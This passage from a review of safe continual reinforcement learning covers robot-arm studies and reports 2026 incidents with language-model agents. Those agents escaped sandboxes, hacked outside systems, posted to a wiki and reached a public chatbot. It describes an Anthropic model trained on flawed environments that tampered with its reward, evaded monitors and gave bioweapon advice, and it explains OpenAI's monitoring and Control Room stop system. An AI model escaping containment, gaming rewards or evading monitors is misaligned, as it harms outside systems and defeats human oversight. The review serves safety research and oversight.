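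Coursey and colleagues attribute the more cautious methods' low success across all three tasks to an inherent conflict between protecting the mug and doing the job. They also acknowledge that Safe EWC's change to the reward can impair learning. The settings seem to have been a large part of the problem. The researchers kept β at 5, a value chosen for robots whose cost per step is at most 1. A mug lying on its side incurs a cost of 90 per step, so the arm loses 450 points of reward each time.

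The limit of 25 for the other safe methods is also much stricter than it looks, because it applies to the total cost of an episode. A mug that tilts by 25 degrees reaches the limit in one step. Over an episode of 500 steps, the average tilt would have to stay below 0.05 degrees, or slightly more if the algorithm discounts later costs. Coursey and colleagues kept the limit because a tilt of 25 degrees seemed acceptable. To permit a brief tilt but prevent a spill, a designer would need a different cost, such as one that is zero until the tilt reaches 25 degrees.

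Forgetting scores become misleading when an agent has learned almost nothing. CPPO-PID's success rate was only about 1 per cent, and dividing tiny changes by so little learning makes them look large. Its score was −0.618, which would normally mean that it got much better at old tasks while practising others. CPO, by contrast, had learned to close the drawer, and its success rate had fallen by 81 percentage points when that task returned.

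In this simulation, a fallen mug does not end the episode, and the arm can in theory set it upright again. The next episode starts with a new mug. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that an agent can avoid irreversible accidents. The guarantees for agents that ask a mentor address those accidents.

### Why costs rise when the task changes

When the arm first switched from the tap task to the button task, CPO's costs jumped, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They jumped again when the button task returned. Safe EWC showed no such spike. Costs also rose at the start of new tasks on the running robots, where the speed limit was the same throughout.

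Coursey and colleagues interpret the spikes as CPO forgetting its safety constraints when the reward changes. Before the first spike, the arm had learned to keep the mug upright while reaching for a tap, but this didn't carry over to pushing the button. The arm had never tried to push the button with a mug in the way, so the first spike can't be forgetting in the strict sense. The second spike fits their interpretation better.

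Outdated measurements may also contribute. CPO predicts the cost of its next policy from the cost of its present one. Suppose the arm's policy cost 20 per episode when last measured on the old task, but costs 2,000 on the new one. CPO can't correct for the increase until it has collected new data. If it updates every 20,000 steps, the arm completes 40 episodes at the higher cost before the first correction. This could happen even if the agent remembered the old task perfectly.

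To separate the two explanations, researchers could save the policy at the end of the tap task, train a copy on the button task, and then run both versions on the tap task without further learning. If the later version tilted the mug more, the agent would have forgotten how to protect it. If both did equally well, the spikes would be due to poor transfer or slow correction.

Safe EWC's lack of a spike is encouraging, but an arm that seldom reaches its target has fewer chances to hit the mug. The EWC methods use the announcement of a new task only to store the old weights. None of the eight methods uses it to make the robot temporarily more careful, an obvious precaution for a rover that has just lost a wheel. In practice the rover would first have to notice the loss, and the study doesn't show how well EWC works when it detects a change late or not at all.

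### Changing the constraint along with the world

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes LILAC+, a method that becomes more cautious before an expected change. It keeps a fixed goal, such as avoiding collisions, but adjusts the rules that serve it. For example, a car might leave a longer gap when it predicts heavier traffic.

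LILAC+ also compares how fast the conditions are likely to change with how fast the agent can adapt, and calls the ratio ρ. If traffic is likely to change by 0.6 units per step and the agent can cope with 0.4, ρ is 1.5, and the agent tightens its rules. Finally, it divides the remaining safety budget B over the N steps still to come, allowing this much cost on the present step:

$$\tau_t=\frac{B_t}{N_t}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R_t+\beta\max(0,\rho_t-1)}$$

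R is the predicted risk, and α and β are weights. The full formula adds a tiny constant to N to prevent division by zero. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the basic allowance is 0.1 per step. If R = 1, α = 1, β = 2 and ρ = 1.5, the allowance falls to 0.033. When the agent proposes an action that breaks any rule, LILAC+ replaces it with a safer one.

Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a motorway, over 30 runs from ten seeds:

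| Constraints | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed rules achieved about 98 per cent of the reduction in violations. Adapting them removed two thirds of the remaining violations but reduced the reward by about 8 per cent. The test was easier than real traffic because the method read current conditions directly from the simulator and had to predict only future ones. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the safety properties depend on accurate detection and prediction, and on a safe action being available, which may not be the case when a car is already too close to a lorry.

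*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys other approaches and sorts them by how the agent adapts. The most cautious kind keeps the agent in familiar conditions, which works only while some familiar conditions remain. A rover with a seized wheel can't return to familiar conditions, because the wheel stays seized wherever it drives.

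A second group of methods adapts after a change has occurred. An algorithm by Chandak and colleagues estimates how a new policy would have performed in past episodes, extends the trend into the future, and adopts the policy only if a cautious forecast of its performance beats the forecast for the current policy. It defines safety as not losing performance, and it assumes that performance changes smoothly. Ding and Lavaei's method restarts its learning periodically and requires advance knowledge of how much the environment may vary. A method by Wei and colleagues removes that requirement but still meets its limits only on average.

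Faster methods try to identify the current conditions from recent experience. Chen and colleagues combine this with planning based on conditional value-at-risk, but their method requires knowing beforehand which states are safe. Yuan and colleagues also predict the next task from the sequence of earlier ones. Their agent blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state, so it too needs a list of the unsafe states for every task.

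Tomashevskiy finds that all but two of the reviewed methods offer only soft guarantees. The exceptions are the method by Yuan and colleagues and one by Carr and colleagues, which also needs a safety specification in advance. The strictest methods therefore depend on knowledge that a changing world makes unreliable. The survey deliberately leaves out catastrophic forgetting, so it doesn't show whether any of these agents would still be safe on returning to an old task.

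Theoretical results limit how much better a method could do. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) studies bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions and its choices do not affect later rounds. It cites a 2009 proof that if the constraints can change arbitrarily from round to round, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and total violations grow more slowly than the number of rounds T. It also describes an earlier algorithm that keeps both to roughly √T + C, where C measures how much the rewards and constraints change. If they change at a steady rate, C grows in proportion to T and the guarantee becomes useless, for the same reason as Jaksch and colleagues' bound for changing environments.

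That algorithm does count violations strictly, so a safe round cannot cancel an unsafe one. An ordinary limit on average cost allows cancelling. A robot limited to an average cost of 25 per episode could incur no cost in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth, and still meet its limit.

### Keeping old safety inside a boundary

EWC only penalizes changes to important weights, so a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh the penalty. *SafeAdapt* (2026) replaces the penalty with a boundary. Before the agent moves on from a task, the method calculates a region around the current network weights in which every policy is certain to remain safe on that task. If a later update would take the weights outside this region, the method moves them back inside. Designers therefore know before the new training begins that the agent will stay safe on the old task.

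In two small grid worlds, Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple, this was the only adaptation method tested that stayed perfectly safe on the old task. Agents trained with EWC or without restrictions could forget safe behaviour. The result supports the suggestion by Coursey and colleagues that future methods should preserve safety explicitly, instead of relying on it to survive along with the reward.

However, the guarantee does not cover safety on the new task, and the boundary may exclude the policies that the new task requires. For example, a cheetah that has to crawl after losing a leg might find no suitable policy within the region that was safe for running. A test with larger grids also suggested that agents confined to the safe region may become less able to learn as the environment grows.

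*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes Safe Continual Domain Adaptation, a method by Josifovski and colleagues that first trains a policy under many simulated conditions. The robot then adapts using a safe learning algorithm and a penalty on changes to important weights, similar to the one in EWC. In robot experiments, the method reduced forgetting while keeping average costs under control. The varied training may help because it leaves the robot with less to change later. However, controlled average costs do not rule out a rare accident that permanently disables the robot.

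## Language-model agents: exploration with real effects and loss of safety training

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. It becomes an agent when developers let it use tools, for example to run code or edit files. They can then train it by reinforcement learning. They give it a task, let it make many attempts, score each one and adjust the network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent's output is partly random, so it explores by attempting the same task in different ways.

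Developers often run these attempts in sandboxes, which OpenAI describes as isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions. When an attempt ends, the developers can discard the sandbox and start another, just as a simulator returns a robot to its starting point. But this resets only what is inside the sandbox, so a message the agent has posted on someone else's website stays there.

Even rare escapes matter because training involves so many attempts. If one attempt in 100,000 affected an outside system, a run of a million attempts would do so about ten times.

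Developers can also restore the agent itself, because they save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, during training. Nobody could restore the rover after a fall. However, restoring a language model does not undo its actions, and people outside the laboratory may have to live with the effects.

### Training, testing and use

An incident is direct evidence about exploration during learning only if the agent was learning at the time. During reinforcement learning in a closed environment, the agent's weights change, but its actions should have no effect outside that environment. A finished model's weights stay fixed during testing. If an agent continues to learn after deployment, its weights change while it acts on real systems.

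Several widely reported incidents in the summer of 2026 happened during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, all during outside organisations' evaluations. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests.

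These incidents show what earlier training can produce, but not how an agent explores while it learns. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation of the Claude incidents. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and they may have explained away evidence to the contrary. A model that believes it is in a simulation has reason to act as if its mistakes will be reset. Anthropic also found the models reckless, meaning willing to do harm to complete a narrow task, and acknowledges that the tests contributed because the instructions wrongly said there was no internet access.

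OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Having people study a model's mistakes is slower than continual learning, but it gives them a chance to check each change.

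SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents wrote to outside websites, and that researchers found about 17,000 posts by the agents on a long-dormant German wiki. This shows that agents can leave lasting traces on other people's systems. The posts are evidence about exploration only if the agents were being trained when they wrote them.

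### The training run of 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This was much less serious than the July attack, but it happened during training, and a reset could not retract what the agent had sent.

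NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should stop at all. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI had tightened its safeguards a month earlier. After the July attack, and early evidence that its next model might have critical hacking abilities, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. Under the new monitoring rules, described in Fortune (2026), tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff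 were to pause the run if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A dangerous run should have lasted at most about an hour after detection, but the September run lasted more than twice as long. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the improvements OpenAI made after July were insufficient.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) made this a general policy. The company now considers training its most capable models responsible only without live internet access. It also isolates them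 at several levels and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out.

OpenAI also built a central stop system called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each research job gets an identification number when it starts.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
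3. If a monitor or a person has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses the request, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

The stop takes effect within 35 seconds and does not depend on the job's own code. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused.

The 35 seconds start with the order to stop, but much of the delay in September came before that order. Letting the monitor order a stop without waiting for a person can shorten this delay, but false alarms will then stop harmless jobs. Suppose ten of a million attempts are dangerous, and the monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless attempt in 10,000. It then stops about 110 jobs, about 100 of them harmless. This may be acceptable to a company that can resume the work later. An agent that has to keep a real machine under control may not be able to stop so easily.

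### Anthropic's paused training environments

Anthropic also changed its training after the summer's incidents, although those incidents were tests. It paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released. (An environment here is a task together with its sandbox and scoring rule.)

For its evaluations, Anthropic had built a classifier that detects attempts to escape, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. If an agent loses reward during training whenever this classifier catches it, the agent can earn more either by behaving well or by avoiding detection. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion. By 31 August, the company had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

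Some of Anthropic's earlier measures dealt with problems that arose during learning. In February, while training Mythos Preview, the company noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and corrected the environments. The rollback worked because the damage was in the model's weights, but it would not have repaired damage to an outside system.

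By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software and the review process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as reward hacks, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated them only after repair. Under the new process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

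Anthropic also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought. Developers try to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. This risk would persist for an agent that never stops learning, because any reward that depends on what a monitor sees gives the agent an incentive to mislead the monitor.

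Anthropic later delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development decisions, including those about training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples).

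OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse rigorously than aviation or nuclear power systems.

The proposal covers the agent's behaviour, the sandbox and the monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main technical measures:

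- Developers should check training tasks for flaws and penalise attempts to exploit them.
- They should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking a run.
- Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought.
- Checkpoints from the training run should help to search for weaknesses in the sandbox.
- Developers should keep records of the agent's actions that nobody can alter.

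The use of checkpoints matters because the agent keeps changing. A sandbox that contained last month's version may not contain this month's.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the argument, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for any incident. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. That rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data for another model or scoring its work. Restoring the original model from a checkpoint would not undo the effects of those uses.

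A safety case that relies on several safeguards must account for the possibility that they fail together. For example, an agent might try to leave its sandbox in one task attempt in 1,000, the sandbox might fail to contain one escape attempt in 10,000, and the monitor might miss one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is one in 100 million per task attempt, or about 1 per cent over a million task attempts. But an agent that finds a gap and earns reward by using it will use it more often, and every copy of the sandbox will have the same gap. The failures are then not independent, and the true chance may be far higher than 1 per cent.

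Raj reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

On 30 November, OpenAI also proposed that other developers accept common limits and demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed levels of capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common rules. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. However, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom.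 A training run could therefore make an agent much more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone.

### Does safe behaviour survive further training?

Anthropic tested whether flawed training environments can undo safe behaviour. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had exploited during earlier training or that reviewers had found exploitable. It then evaluated the model in simulated scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the agent could not affect a real system.

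The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, both inside and outside the company. It would tamper with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons if that satisfied a grader. It also repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several publicly available models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

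The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the additional training caused the change. Because the environments rewarded cheating, the model may have retained its safety training but learned a stronger competing behavior, rather than forgetting the training as a network forgets a danger it no longer encounters. Training a second copy for just as long in environments that did not reward cheating would help separate the effect of cheating from that of further training. Anthropic's public models are a rough substitute, since they went through reinforcement learning in environments that the company had tried to screen.

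The study suggests two remedies: removing exploitable tasks, as Anthropic did in the spring, and adding tasks that reward good behaviour. Anthropic reports evidence that this second kind of training, alignment training, can substantially reduce reward hacking. It also believes that screening out exploitable tasks is a major reason its released models behave better than the deliberately flawed one, but this is harder to establish because the models differ in many other ways.

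Fine-tuning can have a similar effect without exploration. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on specific harmful tasks can become misaligned well beyond those tasks. A test limited to the subject of the fine-tuning could therefore miss this misalignment.

A model that has learned to behave safely might also lose that behaviour during long training on ordinary, harmless tasks unrelated to safety. This problem is closer to the one robot researchers study when they return an agent to an old task. In an Anthropic study, Claude developed methods for correcting alignment failures. The results were encouraging, but the team did not test whether the improvements lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

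Like a hardware trial of a robot, such a test would need many attempts, because the most important failures may be rare. If training raised a model's chance of a dangerous action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, developers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such action. The attempts would also have to include situations that trigger the failures. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in the summer's incidents. It has since added tests such as a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

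### Agents that learn while people use them

OpenAI's safeguards depend on separating training from use. During training, when a model's behaviour is less certain, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on other controls, and requires a safety review before each new stage. A model that kept learning in use would have broad access while its behaviour was still changing. Isolating it would prevent it from doing its tasks, and each update would make earlier evidence about its alignment outdated.

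The training runs at OpenAI and Anthropic resemble continual reinforcement learning in that tasks change, new training alters the same weights as earlier training, and a rare action can have lasting effects. They differ in that the environment can be reset, the agent makes many attempts in parallel, and developers can restore an earlier checkpoint. The September incident is therefore evidence that a closed training environment can fail to contain an agent, but only limited evidence about an agent that learns from its own actions in the world.

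An agent can also change its behaviour without changing its weights. Suppose it keeps notes between tasks and writes its own tools. After a failed attempt, it records that a certain warning is usually a false alarm, and from then on it ignores the warning. Restoring the model's weights would not remove the note, and a test of the model without its notes would not reveal the problem. Developers would have to save and test the weights, notes and tools together, and repeat the test as the agent rewrote its notes and tools. They could also keep safety rules in a part of memory that the agent cannot edit, although a new tool might let it act in ways the rules do not cover.
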